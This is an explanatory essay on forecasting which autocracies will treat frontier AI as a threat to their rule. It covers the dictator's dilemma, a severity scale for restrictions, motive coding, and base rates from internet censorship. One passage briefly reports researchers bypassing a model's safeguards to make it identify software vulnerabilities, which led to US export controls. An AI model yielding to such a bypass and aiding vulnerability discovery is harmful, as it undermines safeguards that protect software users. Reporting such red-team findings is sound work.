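# Predicting which regimes will treat frontier AI as a threat to their own survival

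## The question and the ideas it rests on

Over the past thirty years, governments that do not face free elections have repeatedly had to decide how to handle technologies that their citizens could use against them. The internet came first, then social media and encrypted messaging, and now advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these governments may come to see AI as a threat to their hold on power. Forecasting which ones will, when they will act and what they will restrict is mostly a political science problem, and most of the evidence comes from how governments responded to the earlier technologies.

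That evidence includes a well-known prediction that went wrong. *Democracy's Dilemma* (Farrell and Schneier) recalls that in the 2000s American policy makers, pundits and scholars believed the internet would undermine authoritarian rulers. They expected it to weaken the government's control over debate, show people how many others hated the government too, and make protest easier to organize. *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (Kedzie 1995) had already reported that democracy and network connections tended to go together. In March 2000, in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, President Bill Clinton wished China good luck in controlling the internet, which he compared to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

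Rulers who believed the internet would spread democracy should have kept it out. North Korea largely did. Nearly every other autocracy connected, and the internet did not spread democracy as optimists had expected. Something similar is happening with AI. China's government promotes the industry, and its officials also test chatbots for political loyalty. This behavior suggests that rulers see both danger and benefit in the technology.

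### Two ways to lose power

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The term covers one-party states such as China, military juntas, monarchies such as Saudi Arabia and regimes built around one man. It also covers "hybrid" regimes, which hold elections but make them unfair. Political scientists often use "autocracy", "dictatorship" and "authoritarian regime" interchangeably, as Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) do.

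In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that two conflicts shape politics in all authoritarian states. Rulers face a threat from the population they exclude from power, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control. They also face a threat from their own allies, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. A dictator rarely has enough resources to govern alone, so he depends on party figures, generals and police chiefs. No independent court can enforce the bargain between them, and any of them may resort to violence.

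Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

These percentages are shares of the leaders who fell, so they do not give the chance that a given leader will fall in a given year. They also count leaders, not regimes. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party stayed in power. Regime survival means that the ruling group keeps power, so the 68% overstates the threat from palace coups, and the figures probably understate the threat from mass revolt.

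The two dangers also overlap. In December 1989 the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest so that Nicolae Ceaușescu could condemn riots elsewhere. The crowd turned on him, protests spread across the country, and the army then refused to keep using force. Both the protests and the army's refusal contributed to his fall, and within days he and his wife were dead.

Svolik distinguishes dictators who share power with allies who could still overthrow them from "established autocrats", who have accumulated so much power that their allies no longer pose a credible threat. Established autocrats usually lose office for reasons outside their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Such a ruler has more reason to worry about what a new technology lets the public do than about what it lets his allies do.

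A technology for handling information can affect the danger a ruler faces from elites or from the population. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, points out that a ruler needs credible information about elites' intentions to manage elites, and information about public grievances to manage the population.

### Frontier AI, and the older tools of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. The models learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images, and people use them by typing or speaking ordinary language. An agent is a model with tools that let it search, write and run programs, check the results and try again with little supervision. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also solved some of the most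 famous open problems in mathematics, and they find security flaws in software. More than a billion people use AI. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, are Chinese and some months behind. The wide range of uses is awkward for a ruler, because a system that can help a factory manager or a censor can also help someone organize a strike.

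Governments already had ways of controlling the internet. Filtering blocks chosen sites or content and leaves the rest of the network running. A shutdown cuts off internet or mobile service for a whole region or country. End-to-end encryption makes state surveillance harder. It scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot give the police a readable copy.

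Internet shutdowns show how uncertain the benefit of such measures can be. In *Internet Rights and Wrongs*, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton (2011) described how Egypt's government cut off internet access for almost the entire population on January 28, 2011. Protesters switched to flyers, word of mouth, fax machines and dial-up modems. The government restored the connection after five days, and the president resigned 18 days after the protests had begun. Iran's government survived the protests of 2009, during which it combined a temporary network shutdown with raids, mass arrests and gunfire.

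### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler faces what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma when he can get the benefits of a useful technology only by accepting some added risk of losing power. The idea predates the web. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech given in Paris in early 1986, US Secretary of State George Shultz said that closed regimes faced "an agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technological progress required and falling further behind the West. He noted that most of them already kept photocopiers under lock and key. Kedzie used the phrase "dictator's dilemma" in the title of a longer study in 1997. In *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, the political scientist Jaclyn Kerr (2023) traces the digital version of the concept to two later writers, Daniel Drezner and Ethan Zuckerman, who had rather different drawbacks in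 mind.

In *Weighing the Scales*, a paper first presented in 2005, Drezner uses information cascades to explain why many repressive states look calm for years and then face huge protests without warning. In a cascade, people who are unsure what to do copy what they see others doing. If everyone else keeps quiet, keeping quiet looks wise, even where most people privately want change. A contested election or unrest next door can show people how many others share their discontent. Some of them protest, others see it and join, and the cascade then spreads protest instead of silence. Cheap communication makes this shift more likely because a small amount of public information can set it off. A government can respond by censoring more, but it then gives up some of the economic value of being connected.

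Drezner argues that the dilemma mainly troubles the large group of authoritarian and semi-authoritarian states that want the economic gains. Democracies mostly tolerate the activists, and totalitarian states mostly do without the gains. Some authoritarian and semi-authoritarian states that wanted growth still seemed to escape the dilemma. Singapore, for example, courted foreign investment in information technology while a 1996 law required political parties, religious organizations and people with web pages about politics or religion to register with the broadcasting authority. Drezner also acknowledges that the internet makes it cheaper for governments to monitor people.

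Zuckerman (2008), in *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech*, argues that governments take a political risk when they block websites that activists share with people who use them for trivial things, such as pictures of cats. Precise filtering was technically hard, so most repressive governments blocked whole internet addresses, which cut off harmless material along with the political. After activists posted a video on DailyMotion about the foreign trips of Tunisia's presidential jet, the government blocked the site. Tunisians with no interest in politics then learned that their government feared speech, and some learned to use proxy services to get around the block. Bahrain blocked Google Maps, which had revealed how much land the royal family's palaces occupied, but soon lifted the block. China had reduced the risk because Chinese companies offered video, photo and blogging sites in Chinese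 with built-in censorship, so users still had places to share harmless material.

In a 2011 speech quoted by KUNC (2011), an American public radio station, Hillary Clinton used the phrase "dictator's dilemma" to warn that governments with barriers to internet freedom would eventually have to remove them or accept the harm of keeping them. Others looked at Singapore and China and concluded that governments could sustain control. *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (Kerr, 2014) notes that writers were drawing opposite forecasts from the same trade-off. It argues against treating the trade-off as universal, because the harms and benefits differ between states and change over time. The dilemma is of little use to a forecaster until someone estimates how large each side is.

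### The dilemma as a rule

A simple inequality does that. Let V be the value of office to the ruler and g the gain from the technology, in the same units. Let p be the risk of losing power, as the ruler perceives it, without the technology, and p′ the perceived risk with it. Count losing power as zero. The ruler should adopt the technology if

(1 − p′)(V + g) > (1 − p)V

The left side is the chance of staying in power with the technology, multiplied by the higher value of holding office with it. The right side is the chance of staying in power without the technology, multiplied by the current value of holding office.

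Suppose V is 100, g is 8 and p is 5%. Refusing the technology is worth 0.95 × 100, or 95. If the ruler thinks adoption would raise the risk to 10%, adopting is worth 0.90 × 108, or 97.2, so he adopts. If he expects 15%, adopting is worth only 91.8, so he refuses. The break-even risk is (g + pV)/(V + g), which is 13/108, or about 12%. A gain worth 8% of the office therefore justifies up to about seven extra percentage points of risk.

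Nobody has measured V for a real dictator, and the numbers are only illustrations. The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter.

| Assumption | Highest p′ at which adoption still pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 12.0% |
| Gain of 2 instead of 8 | 6.9% |
| Gain of 20 instead of 8 | 20.8% |
| Refusal leaves p at 10% instead of 5% | 16.7% |
| Losing power costs a further 100 | 8.7% |

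Refusal can itself be dangerous, which a simple comparison of benefits and risk tends to miss. In his 2000 speech, Bill Clinton said that China's leaders knew opening the economy could unleash unrest. He said they also knew that without outside competition they could not attract the investment they needed, and that this failure might be even more destabilizing. If staying out raises p to 10%, refusal is worth only 90, and adoption is the better choice even at a p′ of 15%.

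In the last row, by contrast, the ruler has more reason to refuse. A deposed ruler may go to prison or die, as Ceaușescu did, and losing office is then worth less than zero. A ruler who expects that treatment should refuse at a p′ of 10%, whereas the ruler in the original example would adopt.

Most governments can adopt the technology but restrict some of its uses. Suppose full adoption carries a 15% risk, and restricting political uses lowers the risk to 7% but gives up 3 of the 8 units of gain. Restricted adoption is then worth 0.93 × 105, or about 97.7, which is better than both refusal and full adoption. I would not rely on these particular figures, but the three options rank in the same order over a wide range of values. Restricted adoption is also roughly how autocracies handled the internet.

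The technology may even lower the risk. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that AI improves surveillance, which makes censorship, repression and buying off opponents more precise and cheaper. A ruler who believes p′ is below p faces no dilemma, and any positive gain is enough. The effect may also depend on the strength of the state. *The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021) concludes that social media can intensify strong authoritarian regimes and destabilize weak ones.

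### Whose estimate of the risk

Both p and p′ are beliefs, so two rulers with the same economy and technology can choose differently because one is more frightened, and a government can change its mind while the technology stays much the same. Russia's president Dmitry Medvedev toured Silicon Valley in 2010 and had a presidential Twitter account, but in 2014 Vladimir Putin called the internet a "CIA project". The Arab Spring and large protests in Moscow took place between those dates, and Kerr writes that perceptions of the internet hardened in many nondemocratic states after the protests of the early 2010s. A forecaster who had studied only the internet's capabilities would have had trouble predicting this change.

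Rulers can also be badly wrong. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem, which is that repression can leave an autocrat less secure because it deprives him of information about discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has since modeled this problem formally. The problem also affects the choice about technology, because a ruler whose subjects are afraid to complain has a poor basis for estimating p, let alone p′. He may panic, or he may be complacent, as Ceaușescu's government was when it called the rally that began his fall.

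The inequality also assumes one ruler who weighs everything and decides once. Kerr warns that such models can be too reductive because they treat policy as the deliberate choice of a single rational actor. They can miss piecemeal decisions by many offices, habits left over from earlier policy, and the influence of other states. She still finds them useful for nondemocratic states, where researchers can see little of how decisions are made. Estimates may also differ a good deal within a government. Officials in an economics ministry focus on g and those in a security service on p′, so the decision can depend on which of them the ruler listens to.

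## Deciding what counts as treating AI as a threat

Outsiders rarely learn what a ruler believes about a technology, and they can't reliably infer it from whether his government bans the technology or allows it. A government caught in the dictator's dilemma may adopt a technology it fears, and a government can also ban one for reasons unrelated to the ruler's survival. A forecaster should therefore record the threat judgement (the rulers' belief that the technology could make them lose power) separately from the restriction (a state measure that limits what the technology may do, who may use it or who may supply it).

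| | Government cuts off access | Government leaves access open |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers see a threat to their power | China blocks ChatGPT | Vietnam lets Facebook and Google operate |
| Rulers see no such threat | Italy suspends ChatGPT in 2023 | Canada leaves AI services unblocked |

Vietnam is the easiest of these countries to misclassify. *Digital Control* (Lenz, Volpert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of internet censorship in 20 countries, describes how the Communist Party lets Western platforms operate while pressing them to remove content. The police arrest prominent critics, and a military unit of more than 10,000 people posts in support of the state. Someone who counted only blocked platforms would put Vietnam in the same group as Canada, where *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (Berger and Shavitt, 2024) found no blocking of the AI sites it tested.

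China's place in the table is less certain than it looks, because Berger and Shavitt offer two explanations for its block on ChatGPT. China claims that the chatbot spreads political propaganda, and OpenAI's lead stands in the way of China's own AI ambitions. Both explanations may be true, but only the first concerns the party's hold on power. If a forecaster infers the party's fear of AI from the block and then uses that fear to explain the block, no evidence could contradict the theory.

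### A scale for restrictions

The severity scale describes what a government has done and leaves its reasons aside.

| Level | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Promotion without political controls | Subsidies for AI companies, with no rules on political answers |
| 1 | Political content rules for domestic services | A license that obliges chatbots to refuse questions about the leader |
| 2 | Blocking foreign or unlicensed services | China's block on ChatGPT |
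| 3 | Limiting who may use or build capable systems, or temporary shutdowns | Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 |
| 4 | Refusing or halting the technology | North Korea's near-total refusal of the internet |

As a precedent, Lenz and colleagues sort censorship into legal regulation, technical filtering, information flooding (propaganda from bots and paid commenters) and infrastructure denial. They find a "sliding scale" across regimes. Democracies rely mainly on regulation, hybrid regimes combine filtering with propaganda, and the most restrictive states block physical access. The five-level scale leaves out flooding because a government can fill a platform with propaganda without restricting it.

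The same criteria apply to every type of government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state AI systems, in countries ranging from the United States to China, and found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. If coders judged severity more leniently for democracies, they would be assuming a difference between regimes that the data are meant to test.

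A few rules settle most disputes about the level:

- Use the highest level in force for the general public. Rules for the government's own staff and devices do not count.
- Blocking one foreign company is level 2, even if the block is temporary. A shutdown reaches level 3 when it takes down AI services in general, or the network they need.
- The numbers give an order only. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4, so an average level means little.
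- Code the measure and ignore how well it works.

Iran's internet shutdown shows why a scale needs a rule about duration. After February 28, 2026, according to Lenz and colleagues, the government cut about 98% of the country's external internet traffic, while the domestic network kept running and politically vetted users kept wider access. This counts as level 3 because some people could still connect and the government imposed the measure in wartime. A forecaster has to decide in advance how long such a shutdown can last before it counts as level 4. One year is a reasonable but arbitrary limit.

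The rule ignores effects because many people get around restrictions on AI. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to spot words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific preprints. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service. Anyone who coded by effect would have recorded no restriction in those countries.

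### Evidence of motive

Motive needs its own evidence. In descending order of weight, the main kinds are:

1. Internal documents, such as minutes or instructions to censors. Officials wrote them for each other and had less reason to pose. A single memo may still reflect only one office's view.
2. The wording of laws and orders. Officials must apply the text, so the drafters have some reason to name what they want stopped.
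3. The agency in charge. A government that gives AI to its propaganda department probably has different worries from one that gives it to a privacy regulator.
4. Leaders' speeches. Talk is cheap, and a leader may be addressing voters, rivals or foreign governments.
5. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials, who often have an interest in the story.

Strong evidence overrides weak evidence. If the only evidence is speeches and anonymous reports, the right code is "unclear". This will happen often because internal documents seldom surface. Lenz and colleagues note that most governments rarely disclose even their lists of blocked sites.

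Laws differ in how clearly their wording shows whether they protect the rulers. Thailand prosecutes online speech under lèse-majesté laws, which explicitly protect the monarchy from insult. India's government can block sites that it considers a threat to sovereignty, public order or national security, terms that could cover a terrorist cell or a newspaper that embarrasses the government.

"National security" is especially hard to interpret in an autocracy, where rulers may sincerely regard an attack on themselves as an attack on the country. When Vladimir Putin called the internet a "CIA project", he was expressing fear of a foreign state and possibly fear for his own position. Looking at what a measure would stop helps identify the motive. Regime survival is likelier if the measure stops citizens from criticizing the rulers or organizing against them, and national security is likelier if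 it stops data from leaving the country or keeps a weapon from an enemy. Some measures do both, and coders should record both motives for those.

### Four hard cases

Someone compiling a dataset carelessly could record each of these cases as "government restricts AI". The coder asks whether a state acted, what level the measure reaches and what the evidence shows about motive.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut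 off all customers. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

A state clearly acted, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order counts as level 3 because it limited who could use a capable system.

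The evidence on motive points to national security. The government cited national security authorities, although it gave no details in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which is relevant to whether the order was wise but does little to explain why officials issued it. The terms for lifting the controls are better evidence of motive, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, according to DW. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, also relayed reports that the White House worried about China's access to the model, which is weak evidence but consistent with a national security motive.

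Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, stresses instead that Anthropic had already angered the administration by insisting on limits in a contract with the Department of Defense. If officials wanted to punish the company, the national security label was partly a pretext. Even so, punishing a company is different from fearing that AI will drive the government from power, and nothing in the record suggests that fear. The code for this case is level 3 (national security), with moderate confidence. The same reasoning would apply if China limited foreign access to its own models, an idea under discussion there in 2026.

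AI companies also refuse to serve some countries on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* leaves out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but includes many other autocracies, among them Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Eritrea and Turkmenistan. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to businesses anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from regions it does not serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. These restrictions get no level on the scale because they reflect the fears of the companies that imposed them, not decisions by the excluded countries' governments.

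In China, a supplier's refusal and a state block can overlap. In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt queried 124,728 Chinese DNS servers, which convert a site's name into the numerical address a computer needs. For ChatGPT, 97% of the answers were wrong, which is how China's filters usually block a site. The filters did not block Claude or Google's chatbot in this way. The test covers only one method of blocking, but it suggests that a person in Shanghai who could not use Claude was stopped by Anthropic's policy rather than the state's filter. Both the state and OpenAI restricted access to ChatGPT's maker's services. China had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but developers could still reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface until the company closed that route in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

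Italy's suspension of ChatGPT was less like censorship than it looks. Berger and Shavitt mention Italy as a democracy that had vowed to block AI tools. On March 30, 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI then blocked Italian users. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to blocking one foreign service, which is level 2.

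Nearly all the evidence on why Italy restricted ChatGPT concerns privacy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the authority found OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. The authority also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The conditions for lifting the order included a privacy notice, ways to correct or delete false personal data, and an age check (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). None of them concerned political content. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI had met the regulator's demands.

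The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The coding does not depend on whether it had, because a regulator can act out of concern for privacy and still be wrong about the law.

Governments may restrict the same AI product for different reasons, as the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows. On February 4, 2025, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the order alongside similar ones against TikTok and the Russian security company Kaspersky, which suggests that the common concern was foreign control. In its own ruling, the South Australian Government stated this concern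 more explicitly, warning of "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". It exempted personal devices and open models that agencies run on their own systems after inspecting the code. A government that feared what chatbots might tell its citizens would probably have restricted personal devices too.

These device bans stay off the severity scale because they bind only the state's own workforce, and their motive code is fear of a foreign state. Other measures against DeepSeek need separate entries. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Italy blocked the app over its use of personal data. In South Korea, the industry ministry blocked employees' access on security grounds in the same month that the privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both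 DeepSeek and ChatGPT to protect confidential documents, so China was probably not its main concern. Each entry should therefore cover a single measure by a single body, because a combined entry for South Korea's measures against DeepSeek would mix two motives.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

Forecasting questions about whether a regime treats AI as a threat should focus on an observable measure and leave motive for a second question. "Will Vietnam come to see AI as a threat?" is a poor question because nobody outside the leadership can observe when it changes its mind, and two honest judges could disagree about the answer for years. Vietnam is a useful example because OpenAI already serves it, so a loss of access would not just reflect the company's existing policy.

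| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Country | Vietnam's national government |
| Measure | A nationwide block on public access to ChatGPT that lasts at least 30 consecutive days |
| Date | The block begins, and reaches its 30th day, between January 1 and December 31, 2027 |
| Source | A published government order; failing that, network measurements from a project named in advance |
| Tie-breaking rule | If the evidence still conflicts on January 31, 2028, the answer is No |

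Forecasters should check a question's source before making a forecast. Public trackers work well for formal orders. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry on the DeepSeek direction gives the date, the type of measure and the responsible department. Detecting unannounced blocks requires technical measurements, and Berger and Shavitt found that three established censorship-monitoring projects lacked data on AI sites. A question that relies on such a project could resolve No even if a block exists, because no one measured it.

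"Nationwide" needs a definition too. In Russia, Berger and Shavitt found that one of the largest internet providers blocked the site for Meta's Llama model on some of its servers, while other big providers let users through. Lenz and colleagues report similar inconsistencies between providers in Vietnam. A block could count as nationwide if the providers enforcing it together serve more than half of the country's internet users. The question should also be written so that a withdrawal by OpenAI, or a ban limited to officials' devices, resolves No.

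The motive question, which applies only if the block happens, is whether the best available evidence links the block to political content or to threats against the party's rule. Two people should code the evidence independently, using the ranking above, and they must be allowed to answer "unclear". Even without a block, Vietnam's leaders might see AI as a threat. They could leave ChatGPT open while imposing political rules on domestic chatbots, so a forecaster who cares about the threat judgement should also ask about level 1 measures.

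## Base rates from the spread of the internet

Before looking closely at any one country, a forecaster needs a starting probability. Forecasters usually get one by collecting comparable past cases (a reference class) and calculating the share in which the event occurred (the base rate). The spread of the internet is probably the best reference class for AI, because nearly every autocracy had to decide what to do about it and researchers have had decades to study the results.

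The base rate depends heavily on what counts as holding the internet back. Most autocracies that researchers tested blocked something online, but almost none refused the internet itself.

### Slower spread in autocracies

Early figures give some support to the idea that autocrats resisted the internet. For *The Digital Divide*, Milner (2006) collected data on roughly 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, an average of 12% of the population was online in democracies, against 2% in autocracies. Democracies tend to be richer, but the gap appeared at every income level. The figures were 6% and 2% in middle-income countries and nearly 30% and 17% in rich ones, though hardly anyone in the poorest countries was online under either system.

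Milner's explanation is a version of a broader theory about why elites block technology. Any new technology creates winners and losers, and the groups that expect to lose will use the political institutions they control to stop it. Milner argues that autocrats expect to lose from the internet for the same reasons that optimists once welcomed it, and that they can more easily act on that fear. They are less likely than democratic leaders to lose office over a weak economy, so they can give up some growth, and they need less public support for what they do. In Turkey, by contrast, a few conservative members of parliament wanted a closed national network, but the public did not back them and the government kept the internet open. In terms of the inequality in the first section, Milner's autocrat sees a large rise in risk and cares less about the gain than a democrat would.

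Governments that resisted the internet rarely banned it. Milner lists eight methods of resistance, including filters, online police, compulsory registration and high prices. Around 2000, Jordan's government used taxes and its telephone monopoly to keep access expensive, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online. Censorship can also slow the spread of the internet indirectly. People have less reason to join a network that is censored and watched by the police, and each person who stays away makes it less useful to everyone else. Companies then have less reason to invest, especially where the ruler cannot credibly promise not to interfere with them later.

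She found a smaller difference in her statistical analysis than in the raw figures, where democracies as a group had six times the share of internet users that autocracies had. Following changes within countries over time, she found that each extra point on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, was associated with about 3% more internet users per head. Ten points would therefore go with about a third more users. Much of the sixfold difference probably came from wealth, cities and other lasting differences between countries.

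For a forecaster, the bigger weakness is that Milner measured internet use rather than government decisions. In 2000, 73 of the 184 countries with data had less than 1% of their people online, and many of them were poor. Even Greece, a democracy, had less than 10%. Low internet use is therefore weak evidence that a ruler felt threatened.

### Censors who expanded access

In *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), Rød and Weidmann found that autocracies with stricter press censorship tended to have more of their population online. If fear of free information had kept the internet out, these countries should have connected most slowly. The study covered up to 81 autocracies from 1993 to 2010 and used press censorship scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom. Ten more points of censorship went with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage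 points more of the population online, when the average was about 5%.

These are effects on a single year's growth, because the models control for the previous year's internet use. If a country kept its censorship ten points higher for a decade, the difference would add up to around four percentage points. In the same model, doubling income per person went with about 2.3 percentage points more internet use in a year, seven times the difference associated with ten points of censorship.

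Rød and Weidmann attribute the result to the internet's usefulness to censors. The first people to go online are mostly educated city dwellers, the group most likely to produce political challengers. A state telephone company that connects them can monitor what they read and whom they write to. Saudi Arabia delayed public access until the late 1990s, after it had built a filtering system and routed all foreign traffic through a single gateway. Anyone who tried to open a forbidden site saw a notice that it was blocked, which also reminded them that the state was watching. More than 60% of Saudis were online by the time Rød summarized the study for Good Authority, a political science site.

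The statistical method limits how widely this finding applies. Rød and Weidmann used country fixed effects, meaning they subtracted each country's own average from its figures and compared the country only with itself in other years. Saudi Arabia's censorship score averaged 80.3 over the period, against 69.1 for all the autocracies, but the method removes that difference. For Saudi Arabia, it tests whether internet use grew faster after years when censorship was heavier than usual there.

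This has an advantage, because a country's geography or religion cannot produce the result if it stays the same throughout. But forecasters most want to know whether a strict regime will adopt a technology faster than a lenient one next door, and the study is weaker evidence on that question. Rød and Weidmann state their conclusion as a comparison between regimes, which goes further than their estimates support.

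Military regimes, monarchies and personal dictatorships did not differ detectably in how fast they expanded internet access. Fixed effects partly explain this result, because they compare each country with itself over time, and most countries keep the same type of regime for many years. The result therefore does not show that regime type is irrelevant.

Another possible problem is a shared trend over time. Average internet use in autocracies rose from zero to 20% over the period, and if many governments also tightened control of the press in those years, the two would rise together even if no ruler's decisions linked them. Rød and Weidmann guarded against this by studying yearly changes, testing censorship scores from three years earlier and checking that internet use did not predict later censorship. Their main models still lack a control for each year, so a worldwide trend could account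 for part of the result.

Rød and Weidmann also tested whether the internet brought democracy and found no detectable effect in either direction. Between 2006 and 2010, autocracies with below-median internet use moved toward democracy in 11 country-years and away from it in none. Those with above-median use moved toward it in 7 and away from it in 8. These counts are small and don't adjust for other differences between the countries. An earlier comparison of 152 countries, *The Democratic Effects of the Internet, 1994 to 2003*, linked the internet to more democracy, but Rød and Weidmann respond that such correlations may arise only because democracies were more ready to adopt the internet.

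Up to 2010, letting the internet in does not seem to have hurt autocrats on average. But most of them were also controlling it, so it may still be harmful to them when uncontrolled. The data also stop just before the Arab uprisings of 2011.

### An early gap that closed

Milner found that autocracies held back the internet, while Rød and Weidmann found that they expanded it as they tightened censorship. *Internet diffusion and regime type* (Stier 2017) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Stier argues that the internet spreads faster in democracies at first, because they are better at innovation, and that autocracies catch up once the economic benefits outweigh the risk of democratization. He tested this by comparing countries separately for each year from 1996 to 2013. Autocracies caught up considerably, and by 2013 he found no significant difference between them and democracies. Monarchies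 were ahead of both.

Stier reports in a related book, *Internet und Regimetyp*, that about 50% of people in democracies used the internet regularly in 2013, compared with 28% in autocracies. The gap disappears only after controlling for other differences between the countries.

Stier's phases fit Milner's result well, because her data end in 2001, when democracies still had a large lead. They fit Rød and Weidmann's result less closely, because that study didn't compare autocracies with democracies. Autocracies could have lagged behind as a group even while each one connected more people after tightening its censorship, so Milner's result and Rød and Weidmann's can both be true whether or not the internet spread in phases.

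The gap could also have closed because new technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want the technology have it. The countries that started first slow down first, so latecomers gain on them even if no ruler has changed his mind. Stier's pattern is consistent with rulers weighing benefits and risks, but it doesn't prove that they did. The safest inference is that an autocracy's hesitation in the first few years of a technology is a poor predictor of how widely it will eventually adopt it.

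### How common was filtering?

Most of these regimes connected and then blocked part of what their citizens could reach. The main evidence comes from the OpenNet Initiative, a research project that tested lists of websites in 74 countries. According to its *Internet Censorship Data* (2011), testers checked the same global list of provocative or objectionable sites in every country, plus a local list that the project drew up for each one. Rød and Weidmann found that 28 of the 34 autocracies in the project's data (82%) filtered some political or social content, which is level 2 on the severity scale.

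The share of governments that filtered political content could be lower than 82%, because a government that blocked only pornography would be among the 28. The OpenNet Initiative's *Country Profiles* define political content as mainly sites that oppose the government, along with material on subjects such as human rights and religious movements. Social content covers subjects such as sexuality and gambling.

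A bigger problem is that the 34 autocracies are probably not a random sample, since a project that studies censorship has good reason to test countries where it expects to find some. If the sample were random, the true rate would probably lie between 67% and 92%. If the 81 countries in Rød and Weidmann's main models are a rough total, the project left about 47 untested. The rate for all 81 would be 35% if none of those 47 filtered, 64% if half did and 93% if they all did. A starting figure of about 70% seems safer than 82%, though the evidence is too weak to support it to the nearest ten points.

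Tests that check whether a site loads also miss posts that companies took down under pressure, which is how Vietnam handles much of its censorship. The alternative is to ask experts to rate each country. *Is Remote Measurement a Better Assessment of Internet Censorship than Expert Analysis?*, a review of both approaches, reports that researchers have done little to compare the strengths and weaknesses of the two on a global scale.

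Some autocracies filtered the internet much more than others. *The Dictator's Digital Toolkit* (Hellmeier, 2016) examined why, using OpenNet scores for 34 autocracies. According to its abstract, as reproduced in *Internet Filtering in Authoritarian Regimes* (Schneier, 2017), filtering was heavier in monarchies and in countries that had more social unrest, a neighbor whose regime had changed, or less competition from the opposition. Unrest at home and regime change in a neighboring country would both plausibly make a ruler think he was at greater risk. The result for weak oppositions is harder to interpret, since filtering may help keep an opposition weak.

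Hellmeier's and Stier's results together show that monarchies connected more of their people than other regimes did and also filtered more. In the terms of the inequality, this is restricted adoption. But several monarchies are oil-rich Gulf states that could pay for both the network and the filters, so wealth may explain this pattern as much as monarchy does. With only 34 countries and several possible explanations, a few unusual cases could change Hellmeier's results, and he called for more systematic data on causes and timing.

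### Rationing and refusal

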